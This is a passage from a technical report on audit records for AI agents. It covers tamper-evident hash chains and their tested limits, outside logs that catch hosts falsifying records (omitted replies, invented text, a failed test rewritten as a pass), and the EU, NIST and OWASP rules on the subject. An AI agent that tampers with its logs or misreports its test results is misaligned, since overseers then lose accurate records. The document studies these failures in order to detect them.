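The approval should also come from a system that the agent cannot write to. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent whose chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The log entry therefore shows only that somebody or something triggered a confirmation under the user's account.

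### Two published designs

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a host that records each tool call in stages. The host first records its decision to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. If the call goes ahead, the host records its start and then its completion or failure. It adds these events to the end of a file without rewriting earlier ones, and a developer can use the file to reconstruct the run.

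Jin and colleagues illustrate the design with three tasks: answering support tickets, analysing local data, and writing a scheduled summary unattended. They did not measure how accurately Agentao enforces permissions or how much it slows an agent. Their description includes no hash of the handler, so a harmful update that kept the handler's name could leave the same sequence of events as the harmless version.

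*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that comes closer to producing the sample record. For each action, it stores the proposed call, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its visible effects, the sources the agent had read, the code the agent had loaded, and any agent that had delegated the task. The code field holds hashes of the agent program, its tool wrappers (the code through which it calls tools), and the loaded skills and packages. If a tool runs on a remote server, the wrapper's hash does not identify the handler on that server.

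Structured log fields make an investigation much easier. In a simulated incident, a search by field found the one relevant safety check, while a keyword search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. None of the test searches looked for a particular version of a tool.

The recorder also misses any action that doesn't pass through it. If the text cleaner's handler connects directly to an unknown server, the record of the call will not include that connection unless something else monitors the network.

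### Logs that reveal tampering

An attacker who takes over an agent may also edit its log. A hash chain makes such edits visible by including in each entry the hash of the one before. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization service for agents, entry number *n* has the hash:

*hash*ₙ = SHA-256(*hash*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *entry*ₙ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. To hide the edit, the attacker has to recompute every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log can do this, so a copy of the latest hash has to be kept somewhere else. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that when a company runs its own log, outsiders still have to trust the company.

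Bindschaedler and colleagues add two layers to the chain. The recorder combines the hashes of every 100 entries into one batch hash, then publishes a hash that links this batch to the previous one on a public blockchain. They tested each layer by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions:

| Tampering | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and batch hashes | Batch hashes also published |
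|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone couldn't reveal changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. It also couldn't reveal a second, consistent version of the history. Only the published hash showed which version had come first.

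Recording an entry took about 48 millionths of a second. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. An attacker can still rewrite entries until their batch hash is public, which takes up to 100 seconds at one entry per second. Entries written after the attacker takes over the machine are unreliable even if their hashes are correct.

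Audit logs can contain private documents, which a company may have to delete. aiAuthZ can erase the encrypted contents of old entries without breaking the chain, because the chain covers a hash of the contents rather than the contents themselves.

### A correct chain with false entries

A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the host wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the programming host aider keep false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The host's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

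Non-malicious software can leave gaps in the record too. SWE-agent, another host, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the host rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. This or a similar fault left calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs.

Readers often miss alterations to records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, panels of three people flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

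A second, independent record worked much better. The researchers kept it outside the host, logging every message between host and model, every program that started, and every file that changed. They compared the two records, counting anything missing from the host's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention or a rewrite. On runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

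The outside log has to cover actions as well as messages. In one experiment, the host changed a failed software test into a pass before it told the model or wrote its record, so the messages matched the record. The log of programs still contained the failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

These experiments used five hosts and tasks of at most seven minutes. For loaded code, the outside log would also need to record handler hashes, file reads and network connections, because a text cleaner that reads a password file changes no file and, if its server is already running, may start no new program.

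None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A language model made this assessment from the source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16.

Without an independent record, a company can rarely prove that something did not happen. Suppose it says that its agents ran only approved versions of the text cleaner in November. One reliable record of a run using a version that isn't on the complete list of approvals would disprove this. To support the claim, the company needs evidence that no run is missing from its records. Zhao proves, under a simple model of an audit, that signatures and hash chains on the company's own log cannot provide that evidence. Zhao recommends that auditors call a claim undecidable when the records can neither support nor disprove it, and that they name the missing record.

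### After someone discovers a harmful version

The company first has to find every agent that loaded the harmful version. An inventory of components lists the tools, skills, plugins and packages on each machine, ideally with their hashes. It needs to include past versions, because an agent may have run the harmful version last week and updated since. The official MCP Registry can't replace this history because it doesn't record which tools each version of a server offered.

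Suppose a company's inventory shows that 65 of its 300 agents had the harmful text cleaner at some point, and its audit records show that 30 of them called it. Those 30 are the most urgent cases, but the other 35 are not necessarily safe, because a local server runs some code when it starts and a plugin's hook may run without a call. The audit records should therefore include server starts and hook runs too.

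A search by hash finds only exact copies, so it misses copies that an attacker has edited and republished. The network field can help, because different copies may contact the same address. Skill libraries that agents maintain themselves are harder to search. Li lists merging, splitting and rewriting among the ways such libraries change, so instructions from a harmful skill may survive in a new one. Finding those instructions requires a record of which skills each new skill came from.

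Next, the company has to revoke the harmful version by making every host refuse its hash, even if a user once approved it. Deleting the marketplace listing only stops new downloads from that marketplace. Deletion has done that successfully when platforms acted quickly, as in the July 2026 campaign.

Removal from other catalogues and from users' machines has been much less successful, and copies from the July campaign survived in both. Pandey and colleagues note that people copy skills between repositories and revise them in place, so each copy has to be removed separately.

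The company also has to undo what the tool did, as far as it can. The three attacks that Kan and colleagues tested would each need a different repair. The user could restore the overwritten note from a backup and ask the shop to cancel the order, but would have to change the stolen passwords because the attacker would still have them. The investigator would also have to check the agent's standing instructions and the plugin's data folder for anything the tool left behind. Li's survey treats rollback, a return to an earlier version, as part of managing a skill library. Rollback restores the library but doesn't reverse changes the skill has already made to files, accounts or services.

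### What rules and guidance require

No general EU duty to keep such logs applied to AI agents in late 2026. The EU's AI Act contains a logging duty for "high-risk" systems, including some used in employment and education, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, delayed it. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the rules for these stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028.

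According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The article lists specific log contents only for certain biometric systems, and that list does not include code versions or hashes.

The Act could still cover code loaded at runtime, through its definition of a substantial modification. An annotated edition of *Article 12* includes the definition, which has three parts:

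1. The change happens after the system goes on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements.
3. The change affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applications. A text cleaner that handles spaces better would probably not meet the third condition. A new skill that ranks applicants by different criteria might meet all three, unless the provider had planned for it. The logs must help identify such changes, so a provider has good reason to record when the agent loads new code, even though the article does not mention tools or skills.

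*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes a stricter view, concluding that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This inventory would describe what the agent can do, so the provider would still need a separate list of code versions.

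The technical standards were also unfinished in September. Zhao reports that the international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft, and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records for agents. The draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet the minimum without showing where an email was sent.

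The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, according to its project page. Its July 2026 draft on AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems for later, so it has no field for a loaded tool or an approval rule. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has identified the integrity of audit trails as a gap and wants logs that agents cannot tamper with.

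The most direct guidance on loaded code comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Version 0.5 of its *Agentic Skills Top 10* recommends pinning skills and verifying their hashes to address "Update Drift", and skill inventories and audit logging to address "No Governance". It rates both risks as medium, below malicious skills and supply-chain attacks. The guidance is voluntary and still changing. Pandey and colleagues call it the least mature of the three risk catalogues they used, and found that its online repository and published paper no longer matched.
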